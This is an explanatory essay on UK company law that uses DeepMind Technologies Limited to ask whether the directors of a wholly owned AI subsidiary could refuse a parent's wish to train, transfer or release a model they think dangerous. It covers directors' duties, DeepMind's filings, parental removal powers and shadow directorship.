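# Duties of directors of wholly owned AI subsidiaries, with DeepMind Technologies Limited as the main case

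## The company, its parent and the people called directors

A wholly owned subsidiary is a company whose only shareholder is another company, its parent. Large businesses set up subsidiaries for reasons such as tax, local employment law, or keeping the debts of one activity from falling on another. Each subsidiary has its own directors. In the United Kingdom they owe their legal duties to the subsidiary, not the parent, even though the parent normally chooses them. DeepMind Technologies Limited, the London AI company that Demis Hassabis and others launched in 2010, is a wholly owned subsidiary. Its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain, is Alphabet Inc., which also owns Google.

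Suppose Alphabet wants to train an AI system, move it to another company in the group or release it, and the subsidiary's directors think that would be dangerous. Can they refuse? If they do, can the parent replace them and proceed a week later? A board has independent safety authority only if it can stop or delay the training, transfer or release of an AI system and the parent cannot promptly override it. Whether any subsidiary board has that authority depends mostly on company law.

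### The company as a separate person

English law treats a company as a person that can own property, make contracts, owe money and go to court in its own name. The leading authority is the House of Lords' 1896 decision in *Salomon v A Salomon & Co Ltd*. Aron Salomon made leather boots and shoes, and in 1892 he moved the business into a new company. The law required at least seven shareholders, so his wife, his daughter and four of his sons held one share each, as Legal Wires' *Case Study* (2024) recounts. When the company failed, its liquidator, the person responsible for winding it up and paying its creditors, tried to make Salomon cover the debts, arguing that the company was really just Salomon under another name.

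Lord Halsbury thought the important question, and perhaps the only one, was whether the company "was a company at all". The judges decided that it was, so its debts were its own. Lawyers still repeat Lord Macnaghten's reasoning. As the law firm Skrine summarises it in *same but different*, he held that a company is a different person altogether from the people who form it, and is neither their agent nor their trustee, even when the business carries on exactly as before.

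The rule also applies when the shareholder is a giant corporation. A properly registered company is separate from its owners, however much influence one of them has over it (Valsan, 2020, *National Report on the United Kingdom*). Courts ignore this separation, or "pierce the corporate veil", only in exceptional cases. The UK, unlike Germany, has no special body of law for company groups. An official review of insolvency law in 1982 found the law on groups defective but did not recommend changing it. The group that later prepared the Companies Act 2006 saw no merit in a more integrated regime. A parent therefore stands in the same position as any other shareholder, and the director of an AI subsidiary starts with the same duties as the director of any other UK company.

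Because DeepMind has separate legal personality, Alphabet owns the company (through other companies) but not the company's property, and is not automatically liable for its debts. In DeepMind Technologies' *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, the directors relied on written assurances from Google LLC that it would support the company financially for at least another twelve months. They would have had little need for these assurances if a parent had to pay its subsidiary's creditors anyway.

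### Shares, members and articles

A share is a bundle of rights in a company, usually including a vote and a claim on any dividends. A person on the company's register of shareholders is a member. In a company with shares, "member" and "shareholder" mean the same thing for most purposes. A company limited by guarantee, a form many charities use, has members who agree to join and hold no shares.

DeepMind Technologies has one share, which carries the only vote. The share's nominal value, the face value set when it was issued, is £0.0001. In 2023 the company paid a dividend of £175 million on it.

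The directors manage the company, while the members vote on a few major matters, such as changes to its constitution. The articles of association ("the articles") are the main document in that constitution and divide power between members and directors. The directors listed at Companies House, the UK's public company registry, make up what lawyers call the statutory board. Businesses also use the word "board" for many other bodies, which can cause confusion, as it does with DeepMind.

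### The seven general duties

Every director of a UK company owes seven general duties under the Companies Act 2006:

- Section 171: follow the company's constitution, and use each power only for its proper purpose.
- Section 172: act in the way the director honestly thinks most likely to promote the company's success for its members as a whole.
- Section 173: exercise independent judgment.
- Section 174: use reasonable care, skill and diligence.
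- Section 175: avoid situations where the director's interests conflict, or might conflict, with the company's.
- Section 176: take no benefits from third parties for being a director or for acting as one.
- Section 177: tell the other directors about any personal interest in a transaction that the company is considering.

Under section 170, a director of DeepMind Technologies owes all of these duties to the company, not to its shareholder, to Alphabet, to the group as a whole or to the public. The shareholder's interests still matter under section 172, which defines the company's success by the benefit to its members, but the legal right to complain of a breach belongs to the company.

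The same seven duties apply to directors of subsidiaries, but some details matter a good deal inside a group. The ban on third-party benefits in section 176 does not cover benefits from an associated company, and a parent and its subsidiaries are all associated with one another. A director of DeepMind Technologies can therefore draw a Google salary without breaching that duty. But section 175 covers conflicts between two duties as well as conflicts between duty and self-interest, so someone who sits on the subsidiary's board while owing loyalty to the parent as its employee may have a conflict under that section. In a private company the other directors can authorise the situation, unless the constitution prevents it, but the conflicted director's vote does not count.

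The Act bases these duties on rules that judges had developed over many years, and section 170 requires courts to keep interpreting the duties in the light of those rules. Decisions from long before 2006 therefore still affect what a subsidiary's directors may do today.

### From Alphabet down to DeepMind Technologies

Under section 1159 of the Act, one company is a subsidiary of another if the other holds a majority of its votes. It is also a subsidiary if the other is a member with the right to appoint or remove most of its board, or a member that controls most of the votes alone through an agreement with other members. A subsidiary's own subsidiaries count too, down a chain of any length.

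Section 1159(2) defines a "wholly-owned subsidiary" more narrowly than a subsidiary, as a company with no members except the parent, the parent's other wholly owned subsidiaries, or people acting on behalf of any of them. If one employee held one share for their own benefit, the company would not qualify, although the parent would still control nearly everything. "Company" in this section includes any corporate body, so an American corporation can be the parent of a British subsidiary.

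DeepMind Technologies' accounts name three companies above it:

| Company | Home jurisdiction | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet Inc. | Delaware | Ultimate parent, listed on Nasdaq |
| Google LLC | Delaware | Intermediate parent |
| DeepMind Holdings Limited | England and Wales | Immediate holding company and sole member |
| DeepMind Technologies Limited | United Kingdom | The wholly owned subsidiary |

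There may be other links in the chain of ownership. Alphabet's list of its significant companies, *Subsidiaries of the Registrant* (2026), includes Google LLC and another Delaware company, XXVI Holdings Inc., but no DeepMind company. Alphabet leaves out subsidiaries that would not be significant even when combined, so the omission does not cast doubt on its ownership of DeepMind.

Companies House's *Persons with significant control*, the public register of who controls a company, listed Alphabet itself for DeepMind Technologies until 4 November 2019, when DeepMind Holdings took its place. The current entry lists DeepMind Holdings as having "75% or more" of the votes and the right to appoint or remove directors. A shareholder with 80% of the votes would have the same entry, so the register alone does not prove full ownership. However, the accounts describe the company as wholly owned by DeepMind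 Holdings at the end of 2024, and they refer to the "fellow wholly owned subsidiaries of Alphabet Inc."

### The company, the division and the brand

People who talk about "DeepMind" usually mean the business division Google DeepMind or the name on its products, rather than the company DeepMind Technologies Limited. The three overlap, so it is easy to mistake a fact about one for a fact about another.

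The company sells research and development services to the rest of the group, and earned £1,325 million this way in 2024. Other Alphabet companies employ the people who do its work, and charge the company for them. Staff and related costs came to about £1,012 million that year.

The division dates from April 2023, when Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both Google and Alphabet, combined DeepMind with the Brain team from Google Research. In Google's announcement he called the result a "unit" and a "group". In a message to staff that Google DeepMind (2023) published the same day, Hassabis promised a new "Scientific Board" to oversee the unit's research. The Scientific Board is a management committee, and joining it does not make anyone a company director. The directors of DeepMind Technologies described the merger in their 2024 report as an "internal alignment of priorities" that had "no impact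 on the operations of the company". Although researchers and the press saw the merger as one of the largest reorganisations in AI, it had very little effect under company law.

The same gap appeared again in August 2026, when Pichai announced in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would give up day-to-day control and become "Chair of GDM", as well as Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu would lead the division as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Hassabis left the statutory board in January 2014, according to Companies House's *Officers*, although "Chair" sounds like the head of a company's board. Neither he nor Kavukcuoglu was among the directors on the register in November 2025. The "chief" in the headline of Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026) is Kavukcuoglu, and the word describes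 his job in the division.

Some staff saw the August changes as a loss of independence. *Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO* (Nolan, 2026) reports that engineers said Google was partly absorbing the lab and that power was moving from London to California. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. The disagreement bears on who makes decisions, but it concerned managers and reporting lines, which Pichai can change without altering share ownership or any director's legal duties.

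Google DeepMind's website presents Gemini, Veo, Genie and other models under one brand, whichever companies in the group built or own them. A brand is property, so it has no directors and cannot make decisions. In its *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report that US law requires of listed companies, Alphabet put its central AI research, including the development of frontier models, under "Alphabet-level activities" rather than under the Google DeepMind name.

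Under section 170, directors owe the general duties only to their company. A division cannot be owed these duties because it is not a legal person. For the same reason, it cannot own a model, sign a contract or sue a manager who fails it. Its leaders owe duties to whichever company employs them, and they run the division with authority that their superiors gave them and can withdraw.

As Valsan notes, the law can impose directors' duties on someone who never formally joined the board. Those duties can apply to a de facto director, who acts as a director without a valid appointment, and to a shadow director, whose instructions the appointed directors are accustomed to follow. Leading Google DeepMind does not by itself make a person either of these. A court would look at what that person did in relation to the company.

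A decision by the head of Google DeepMind to delay a Gemini model would depend on Pichai's continued support, whereas the directors of DeepMind Technologies would have legal powers under the company's articles to withhold its research. They would have to use those powers in line with the seven duties, and they could refuse only on behalf of their own company. DeepMind Technologies supplies research to the rest of Alphabet, and its directors may have no say over what another Alphabet company does with a model it already has.

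## What DeepMind's filings show about its board

### The directors since 2014

Before Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the people who ran the lab also sat on its statutory board. Companies House lists six directors just before the sale: the founders Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the investors Jaan Tallinn and Luke Nosek, and the executive Bart Swanson. Tallinn had also co-founded a Cambridge research centre on human extinction risks, including those from AI. All six directors resigned on 24 January 2014.

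Six people joined the board between that day and November 2025:

| Director | Occupation on the register | Time on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Kenneth Yi | Attorney | From 24 January 2014 |
| Daniel Brunton | Solicitor | 24 January 2014 to 7 June 2016 |
| Graham Law | Corporate director | 24 January 2014 to 16 November 2015 |
| Paul Manicle | Regional controller | 16 November 2015 only |
| Ronan Harris | Company director | 16 November 2015 to 25 October 2022 |
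| Valentine Bohan | Business executive | From 29 December 2022 |

Hassabis had given his occupation as neuroscientist. None of the people who joined after him gave one in research or engineering.

For about nine weeks at the end of 2022, after Harris left and before Bohan arrived, Yi, an attorney, was the only director of a company with more than £1 billion in annual turnover. This was lawful, since a private company needs only one director. Yi's contact address is Alphabet's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and Bohan's is Google's office in Dublin. According to the register, Yi lives in the United States and Bohan in Ireland, so this London company has no director who lives in the UK.

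A board like this is common in large groups. Most subsidiaries need someone to approve the accounts and sign documents, and in-house lawyers and finance staff can do that. A lawyer can also ask experts for advice before deciding whether an AI system is dangerous. But Yi and Bohan would first need someone to tell them there was a decision to make, and the researchers who would know work for other Alphabet companies.

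Yi and Bohan were still the only directors in November 2025. In a July 2026 report on how quickly it pays suppliers, DeepMind (2026) named Bohan as the person who approved it, so he was evidently still acting for the company then.

### What the company owns and earns

The accounts are the best public source on what the board controls. The figures here run to the end of 2024, and the company had until 30 September 2026 to file its accounts for 2025.

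| £ million | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turnover | 1,365 | 1,081 | 1,527 | 1,325 |
| Administration expenses | 1,254 | 1,010 | 1,391 | 1,114 |
| Profit after tax | 102 | 61 | 113 | 174 |
| Total assets | 833 | 516 | 545 | 687 |

All of DeepMind Technologies' turnover comes from other Alphabet companies, and the group's companies agree the prices among themselves. The directors explain in the 2024 accounts that the company includes a margin in its fees and bases its revenue on "underlying financial results as agreed between parties". From 2021 to 2023, turnover exceeded administration expenses by 7% to 10%. In 2024 the gap grew to 19%, so profit rose by more than half even though turnover fell by £202 million.

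In an ordinary business, that would suggest that the managers had cut waste or found better customers. Here it may have more to do with how Alphabet divides money between its companies. Tax authorities limit this, since they generally expect members of a group to charge each other roughly what unrelated companies would. Ernst & Young, the company's auditor, reviewed the company's policy on these prices. Even so, the profit is poor evidence of the board's performance, and the directors have no outside customers to sell to if the group stops buying.

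The group's charges for staff and related costs, the largest expense, rose from £826.2 million in 2023 to £1,011.9 million in 2024. Other administration expenses fell from about £564 million to about £102 million. The directors attributed the overall fall in expenses to lower charges from the group, but did not say what the earlier charges were for.

The company owns very little that it could withhold. Of its £687 million in assets, £459 million was money that other Alphabet companies owed it, and most of the rest was tax it expected to get back. The balance sheet shows no cash because the company puts its cash into a pool the group runs and records it as a debt the group owes. Its physical property came to £176,000, all of it furniture and fittings. It also had computer equipment that originally cost £709,000 but was written down to nothing.

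DeepMind Technologies' £709,000 of old computers are not enough to train a frontier AI model. Its researchers must be using machines that belong to another company, very probably one in the Alphabet group, so its directors could not stop a training run by switching off DeepMind's own hardware.

Ownership of the research is harder to determine because it depends on contracts that the group has not published. The company lists no models, patents or software among its intangible assets, only £1.2 million of goodwill. But it records research spending as an expense in the year it occurs, and accounting rules often keep inventions that a company develops itself off the balance sheet. DeepMind Technologies might therefore own valuable rights that its accounts leave out, or its customers in the group might own everything it produces.

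Suppose Yi and Bohan voted to stop work on a model they considered dangerous. DeepMind Technologies could stop providing its services, subject to its contracts. But the researchers' employers could then assign them to another Alphabet company, where they could continue the same work on the same machines. The directors' strongest option would probably be to try to withhold any rights DeepMind Technologies owns in the research.

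Refusing would also cost the company some or all of its income, and it would have to collect money from the group to pay its bills. In the accounts, the directors cite a promise of financial support from Google LLC, one of the companies they would be defying.

The company's dealings with outsiders are small by comparison. Its July 2026 report covers about £15 million of supplier invoices over six months, and DeepMind typically uses Google's standard purchasing terms.

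### The section 172 statement

If the directors had a role in AI safety, one might expect to read about it in their yearly statement on section 172, the duty to promote the company's success. Section 414CZA of the Companies Act has required these statements for financial years beginning in 2019 or later. The directors must describe how they "had regard" to six matters that section 172 lists:

- the likely long-term consequences of decisions
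- the interests of employees
- relationships with suppliers, customers and others
- the effect on the community and the environment
- the company's reputation for high standards of conduct
- fairness between members

The rule exempts small and medium-sized companies, but DeepMind Technologies is far too large to qualify, and being a subsidiary did not exempt it either. An unlisted company must also put its statement on a website, and Alphabet's corporate site hosts DeepMind's *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act* for 2024.

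Section 414CZA is only a reporting rule, so it does not require directors to reach any particular decision or to give safety more weight than profit. The auditor checks whether the strategic report, which contains the statement, is consistent with the accounts and meets the legal requirements, but not whether the directors considered the right things.

The 2024 statement is short and general. The directors say they acted in good faith, considered the company's stakeholders and had regard to all six matters. They also say the company has effective ways of spotting, assessing and reducing its risks, but they do not describe any of them. They do not mention AI safety, dangerous capabilities, testing, or any decision to train or release a model. The closest reference is to the company's mission to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity and improve billions of people's lives".

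According to DeepMind's filings, management reports to the Alphabet board during the year on business relationships, research collaborations and compliance, "and that information is shared with the Company's directors". Management therefore reports first to the ultimate parent's board, although one would expect it to report first to the company's own directors. The statement does not specify who passes the information on, how soon, or whether the directors get all of it.

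Management may prepare one set of papers and send it to both boards, in which case the order of the sentence means little. The list of topics is a bigger concern for safety, because a reader cannot tell whether "compliance matters" includes the results of safety tests.

The directors also say that they delegate day-to-day operational decisions to management, as is normal for a company of this size. In the same statement, they say that other Alphabet companies employ the whole workforce, so the managers presumably work for those companies. They may follow the directors' instructions in practice, but their employers decide their pay and promotion.

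According to DeepMind's accounts, engagement with stakeholders happens at an "operational and Alphabet Group level". This leaves out the company's own board, which sits between those two levels. The directors refer readers to the review of the business for the year's "principal decisions", but that review covers turnover, expenses, assets and the 2023 merger with Google Brain without identifying any decision the board made.

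The wording has changed little in recent years. In the DeepMind Technologies accounts for 2022, the mission was to "solve intelligence to advance science and benefit humanity". The current mission, which includes the word "responsibly", first appears in the company's accounts for 2023, the year of the merger. The passages on risk, delegation and the Alphabet board stayed almost the same. One of the few changes in 2024 appears to be a mistake. The directors used to refer readers to page 2 of the strategic report, but now refer them to "note 2", although the report has no numbered notes.

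Alphabet seems to use a template for these statements. Google Health UK's *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act* for 2023 opens in nearly the same words as DeepMind's, except that its directors also say they considered the interests of the company's employees. The DeepMind version presumably leaves that phrase out because DeepMind Technologies has no employees.

Template wording is weak evidence either way. The sentence about the Alphabet board may not describe what happens at DeepMind, and the omission of AI safety does not prove that Yi and Bohan have never discussed it. Companies often disclose only what the law requires. Large UK companies have to report on energy and emissions, so the 2024 accounts contain tables and detailed notes on greenhouse gas emissions, including an estimate of 7,300 tonnes from business travel and commuting. Section 414CZA does not name AI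 safety as a topic.

The list of the company's main risks is harder to excuse, because the directors choose what to include in it. For 2024 they named competition in a fast-changing market, changes in the law, and failure to attract and keep talented staff, all of which are risks to the business. They did not list the risk that an AI system could seriously harm people, although several of DeepMind's founders have publicly warned about that for years.

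### The new titles of August 2026

The messages to staff that Google published on 5 August 2026 describe the new roles of Hassabis, as "Chair of GDM", and Kavukcuoglu, as head of the division. Pichai put Kavukcuoglu in charge of Gemini model development, frontier research, the Gemini app and the developer teams. Hassabis wrote that he wanted time to focus on the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work). He would also keep running Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company.

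A company's chair usually leads board meetings, and the chief executive usually answers to the board. At Google DeepMind, Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai, and Hassabis advises both. Hassabis's new role may carry considerable influence, but he described it as "strategic", and neither message gives him power to overrule Kavukcuoglu.

Neither title brings a seat on the statutory board of DeepMind Technologies. A person becomes a director when someone with the power to do so appoints them, and neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned any such appointment. If one followed later, the public register should show it quickly. The filing history at Companies House shows that when Harris left and Bohan joined in 2022, the company reported each change within a day.

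Nolan (2026) points out in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that the division no longer has its own chief executive. In practice, this may be less of a demotion for the unit than it looks, since Kavukcuoglu was already running DeepMind day to day, according to Peers in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left at the same time to start a separate company. According to Nolan, Dean told the *New York Times* that working outside a public company leaves room for choices that do not purely serve its financial interests. Dean was talking about research, but holding back a profitable model would also be that kind of choice.

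### What the filings leave out

UK companies must keep minutes of their directors' meetings, but they do not have to publish them. Ernst & Young reviewed DeepMind Technologies' board minutes as part of its audit, mainly to look for breaches of the law. The accounts record one board meeting or written resolution, which approved the accounts themselves on 23 July 2025. The filings do not show whether the board spent the rest of the year on difficult questions about AI or did little except paperwork.

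The terms on which the board delegates its powers are also private. For example, the board could have told management to refer certain safety decisions to the directors. Such an instruction would be important evidence that the board has a real role, but the company would not have to file it.

The accounts also do not show which Alphabet companies buy the research, or on what terms. The directors used an exemption that allows a wholly owned subsidiary not to disclose its transactions with other wholly owned members of the group, and they chose not to break down the turnover. If the service contracts allowed DeepMind Technologies to suspend work on safety grounds, or to restrict what its customers do with the results, its directors would have more power than is apparent from the accounts.

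Informal influence is the hardest thing to see from outside. Hassabis led DeepMind for more than twelve years after he left its board, and he probably had far more say over its research in that time than any registered director. He did not need a board seat for that, because Google's leaders wanted to keep him and researchers wanted to work with him. Such influence might delay a dangerous model, but it depends on people continuing to listen, and his successor would not automatically inherit it.

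## How a sole shareholder controls the board

DeepMind Holdings owns the only share in DeepMind Technologies, so it wins every shareholder vote. Company law gives shareholders only a few powers over a board, but a sole shareholder can use them without being blocked by rival shareholders, which often happens in companies with several owners.

Shareholders act mainly by passing resolutions. An ordinary resolution needs a simple majority of the votes, and a special resolution needs at least 75%. A sole shareholder can pass either kind at any time, but it must still use the kind that the law or the articles require.

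A company can write its own articles or use the standard set in *The Companies (Model Articles) Regulations 2008*. These "model articles" apply by default to companies formed since October 2009, except where a company's own articles exclude or change them.

### The parent's powers

A sole shareholder's simplest power over the board is to appoint directors. Under model article 17, the shareholders can appoint a director by ordinary resolution, and the existing directors can also appoint one. The model articles set no maximum number of directors, so a parent that disagrees with two directors can leave them in place and appoint three more to outvote them.

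Shareholders in divided companies also try this, but it is harder for them because, unlike DeepMind Holdings, they have fellow shareholders who may oppose them. In *Simon Philip Webster & Anor v ESMS Global Limited & Ors* (2025), two shareholders wanted to break a deadlock on the board by adding an independent director. In March 2024 they asked the company to circulate written resolutions to its shareholders. They had already gone to court in Guernsey against another family of shareholders over whether a trust company could vote its shares.

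Under model article 4, the parent can also pass a special resolution directing the board to take, or not to take, "specified action". An order to transfer a particular model to Google LLC would fit those words. A general order to do whatever Google asks probably would not, because it specifies no action. The resolution cannot invalidate anything the directors did before the parent passed it. If the board had already signed a contract with an outside laboratory, for example, the parent could not use article 4 to cancel it.

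Section 21 of the *Companies Act 2006* lets shareholders change the articles, again by special resolution. This is the broadest power, because the board gets most of its authority from the articles. A parent could require its own consent for any decision to withhold research, or give itself new rights to appoint and dismiss directors. The main obstacle would be an entrenched article, which shareholders can change only by meeting a stricter condition.

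Shareholders can remove a director under section 168 by passing an ordinary resolution at a meeting. They can do so regardless of the director's contract with the company, although the director may be entitled to compensation. According to the law firm Clarkslegal, in *Removing a Director under the Companies Act*, a company cannot enforce an article excluding this right.

A director facing removal under section 168 has some protection. The shareholder must give the company special notice, normally at least 28 days before the meeting, and the director can send written arguments to the shareholders beforehand and speak at the meeting. Under section 288 of the *Companies Act 2006*, shareholders cannot use a written resolution to avoid the meeting. According to the Act's official notes, the meeting is a way to secure the director's right to be heard.

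Section 168 leaves intact any other power to remove a director. Many groups put a clause in a subsidiary's articles that lets the parent remove a director by written notice to the company. The removal takes effect when the notice arrives, without a meeting, a waiting period or a right for the director to be heard. The model articles contain no such clause, so a parent that wants one has to add it.

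Finally, shareholders who all agree can often act without a meeting or a formal resolution. In *Re Duomatic* (1969), a liquidator tried to recover pay that directors had taken without a shareholder vote. The High Court held that when every shareholder entitled to vote agrees to something they could have approved at a meeting, their agreement binds the company as a resolution would. In *Cane v Jones* (1980), the same court applied this reasoning and held that an agreement between all the shareholders had changed the company's articles without a special resolution.

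The Duomatic rule developed largely in small companies, where, as the Insolvency Service observes in *Decision making and meetings* (2011), people often take decisions informally. It suits a wholly owned subsidiary equally well, because a sole shareholder's consent is always unanimous. It also stops a board from stalling by delaying a written resolution. Directors normally have up to 21 days to circulate a resolution that a shareholder proposes, but a sole shareholder can make the decision itself and give the company the details.

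The shareholder must know what it is agreeing to, and its consent cannot excuse everything, especially where creditors would lose out. Its consent probably also cannot replace the meeting required to remove a director under section 168, because the right to be heard belongs to the director and the shareholder cannot waive it.

### When the parent has given no valid instruction

Model article 3 makes the directors responsible for managing the company's business and lets them use all its powers for that purpose. Shareholders can override them only through the powers described above.

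The classic authority on directors' "right to manage the company" is *Automatic Self-Cleansing Filter Syndicate Co Ltd v Cuninghame*, a 1906 Court of Appeal decision (listed in Roach, *Company Law*). Shareholders with about 55% of the votes resolved to sell the company's assets to another company, but the directors thought the sale was a bad idea and refused to carry it out. The articles required a three-quarters majority for shareholders to interfere in management. The court held that the directors were not simply agents of the majority shareholders and did not have to obey a smaller majority than the articles required.

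A similar dispute came up three years later in *Salmon v Quin & Axtens Ltd*. The articles gave each of two managing directors a veto over certain property deals, and one of them used it. The shareholders voted by a simple majority to go ahead anyway, and the courts stopped them. The shareholders could have removed the veto by changing the articles, but that required a larger majority than they had.

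These cases protect the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary much less than they protected the directors who won them. Cuninghame's opponents were about 20 percentage points short of the majority they needed. DeepMind Holdings has 100% of the votes, so the directors of DeepMind Technologies could insist only that Holdings follow the correct procedure.

The procedure still determines who has made a decision. Suppose Sundar Pichai emailed Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan, DeepMind Technologies' two directors, and told them to send a model to Google. Pichai is the chief executive of Alphabet, but Alphabet is not a member of DeepMind Technologies. The directors would learn from his email what the group's management wanted, and they might well agree, but the email would not bind them and they would still have to decide for themselves.

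An email from someone authorised to act for DeepMind Holdings would be a harder case, because under the Duomatic rule a sole shareholder's informal decision might have the same effect as a special resolution under article 4. A court would want to know whether the sender was using the shareholder's power to direct the board or just passing on a request from management. Yi and Bohan could reasonably ask for a signed resolution, but DeepMind Holdings could produce one within the hour.

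A formal instruction would appear on the public record, because sections 29 and 30 of the Act require a company to send Companies House every special resolution, and any unanimous agreement with the same effect, within 15 days. From October 2017 to October 2023, Companies House's *Filing history for DeepMind Technologies Limited* has only one entry for resolutions, dated 28 October 2019. The company filed it with a solvency statement and a statement of capital, the usual paperwork for reducing share capital. Unless the company broke the filing rules, its shareholder gave the board no binding instruction in those six years. It probably never needed to, because the board members already worked with the group and had little reason to refuse.

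### Independent judgment and directors who work for the parent

Section 173 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires a director to exercise independent judgment. The directors of a subsidiary can take the parent's advice and adopt its strategy, but they cannot treat its wishes as decisive and approve a transaction without thinking about it.

A director does not breach the section 173 duty by following an agreement that the company has properly made and that limits what its directors can decide later, or by acting in a way that the company's constitution authorises.

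The exception for agreements reflects *Fulham Football Club Ltd v Cabra Estates plc* (1992). The club's directors had promised to support a developer's plans for its ground, in a deal that brought the club money. They later changed their minds and argued that directors could not give up their freedom to act in the club's interests. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because directors use their judgment when they agree to a contract. They can commit themselves to a course of action if they honestly believe, when they make the contract, that it is good for the company.

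If DeepMind Technologies had a contract to deliver every finished model to Google, its directors could hand one over without breaching section 173, even if they would have preferred to keep it. This exception covers only agreements made by the company. A director's employment contract with Google might require that person to follow a manager's instructions, but DeepMind Technologies is not a party to that contract, so it does not reduce the director's duty to the company.

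The exception for the constitution gives a parent more scope to direct the board. Under Article 4, for example, directors who obey a valid special resolution are doing what the articles provide for. Articles could go further. Valsan describes an accounting rule that treats one business as the parent of another if it has a "dominant influence" over the other. That includes a right, under the articles or a written contract that the articles permit, to give the subsidiary's directors binding directions, whether or not those directions benefit the subsidiary. The rule determines only whose results go into the group's accounts, but Parliament evidently expected some companies to have such arrangements.

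Both exceptions apply only to section 173. A director who follows the articles still owes the other six general duties, including the duty of care.

Directors like Yi and Bohan are often called nominee directors, meaning that a shareholder chose them, usually from its own staff. In *Kuwait Asia Bank EC v National Mutual Life Nominees Ltd* (1991), a bank owned 40% of a New Zealand finance company and had appointed two of its employees to the five-member board. The Privy Council, then New Zealand's highest court, said that the two employees had to disregard the bank's interests and wishes while acting as directors, and could not use its instructions to excuse a breach of duty. Appointing and employing them did not by itself make the bank responsible for their alleged negligence.

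In *Hawkes v Cuddy* (2009), a case about the owners of a Welsh rugby club, the Court of Appeal held that being nominated as a director does not in itself create a duty to the nominator. A nominee may owe such a duty for another reason, such as a job with the nominator, but that duty cannot reduce what the nominee owes the company as its director.

A Google employee on DeepMind Technologies' board is legally required to put DeepMind Technologies first at its board meetings, but Google can still affect their pay and promotion. The law does not prevent that pressure, but a director who gives in to it cannot use it as a defence. An employee who expected to lose their job for refusing might give in anyway, particularly since the parent could then appoint someone more willing.

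Lawyers who advise corporate groups tend to focus on the board's records. Tretzmueller-Szauer (2024) recommends in *Corporate Governance of a Subsidiary in a Group Context* that a subsidiary's board have enough information, weigh the advantages and disadvantages for the subsidiary, and minute its decisions. This helps show that the directors made up their own minds. It also protects the parent, since evidence of complete control could help someone sue it over the subsidiary's conduct. Good minutes are therefore some evidence of independence, but a parent has its own reasons for wanting them.

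### Shadow directors

If a board always does what its parent wants, the law treats the parent as a director to some extent. Under section 251, in Part 10 of the *Companies Act 2006*, anyone whose instructions the directors are "accustomed" to follow is a shadow director. Witney, in a paper on the duties of shadow directors, traces the definition to a 1917 statute.

"Accustomed" implies a pattern, so one instruction would not normally be enough. In *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverell*, reported in 2001, the Court of Appeal held that real influence over part of a company's affairs could be enough to make someone a shadow director, even if the directors sometimes used their own discretion. The general duties apply to a shadow director as far as they are capable of applying.

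Nearly every active parent might meet this definition, so section 251(3) provides that a corporate parent does not become a shadow director of its subsidiary "by reason only" that the subsidiary's directors are used to following its instructions. If Yi and Bohan had followed every instruction from Alphabet for ten years, they would still owe DeepMind Technologies the seven general duties, but that alone would not make Alphabet owe those duties too.

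The exception has several limits:

- It protects a company that instructs its own subsidiaries, including those further down the chain. Alphabet, Google LLC and DeepMind Holdings all qualify. A sister company that gave DeepMind Technologies instructions would not.
- It covers the general duties, the rules on transactions that need members' approval, and the rules on contracts with a sole member who is also a director. It does not cover the duty to declare an interest in an existing transaction, or liability for wrongful trading, which can arise when a company carries on after its directors should have seen that insolvency was unavoidable.
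- It applies where following instructions is the only ground. A parent whose staff effectively ran the subsidiary's board themselves might be a de facto director.
- It protects only a "body corporate", so a human being cannot rely on it.

The last limit could matter to senior executives. The law firm Sterling Law warns that a dominant figure within a parent could be a shadow director of the subsidiary even if the parent is not. The courts have been cautious. In *Re Hydrodam (Corby) Ltd* (1994), a liquidator argued that two directors of a parent company were shadow directors of its subsidiary. The judge held that taking part in the parent's board decisions did not make them shadow directors, because any resulting instructions came from the parent.

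Pichai would probably have the same answer if he set policy for all of Alphabet and it reached DeepMind Technologies through the usual channels. That answer would be weaker if he personally told Yi and Bohan how to vote, year after year, and they always complied. He would then owe duties to DeepMind Technologies, but its shareholder would have little interest in enforcing them against him.

### Replacing a board that refuses

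Suppose DeepMind Technologies owns a new model and Alphabet wants it transferred to Google LLC. Two directors, Yi and Bohan, think the model is dangerous and vote against the transfer. How long can they block the transfer?

Under section 168, DeepMind Holdings would give the company special notice that it intends to remove both directors and appoint replacements, and would require the board to call a shareholders' meeting. The company must immediately send copies of the notice to Yi and Bohan, who can respond in writing. They have 21 days to call the meeting, which can take place up to 28 days after they call it, so they could stay in office for seven weeks by using all of that time.

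If the directors refuse to call a meeting, DeepMind Holdings can call one itself once the 21 days are up. It would ordinarily have to give 14 days' notice, so the directors would stay in office for a little over five weeks. They could stay longer by calling the meeting themselves as late as the rules allow.

One representative of DeepMind Holdings is enough for a valid meeting. The representative would have to let Yi and Bohan explain why the model is dangerous before voting to remove them.

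The meeting can take place before the 28 days of special notice have passed. If somebody calls it for an earlier date after the company has received the special notice, the Act still treats that notice as properly given. The sole shareholder can also agree to shorter notice of the meeting.

| Route | What the parent does | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Section 168, with a board that delays | Gives special notice, then waits for the board to call a meeting | 7 weeks |
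| Section 168, with a board that refuses to call a meeting | Calls the meeting itself after 21 days | Just over 5 weeks |
| Section 168, with no obstruction | Gives special notice and votes at the meeting | 4 weeks |
| Articles that allow removal by notice | Sends the company a written notice | Same day |
| Articles with no such clause | Adds the clause by special resolution, then sends the notice | Same day |
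| Appointing extra directors | Passes an ordinary resolution in writing | Same day |

The parent chooses how to remove a director, so the slower procedures protect the director only if the parent agrees to use them. Section 288 forbids using a written resolution to remove a director under section 168, but it does not prevent the parent from using one to change the articles and create another way of removing directors.

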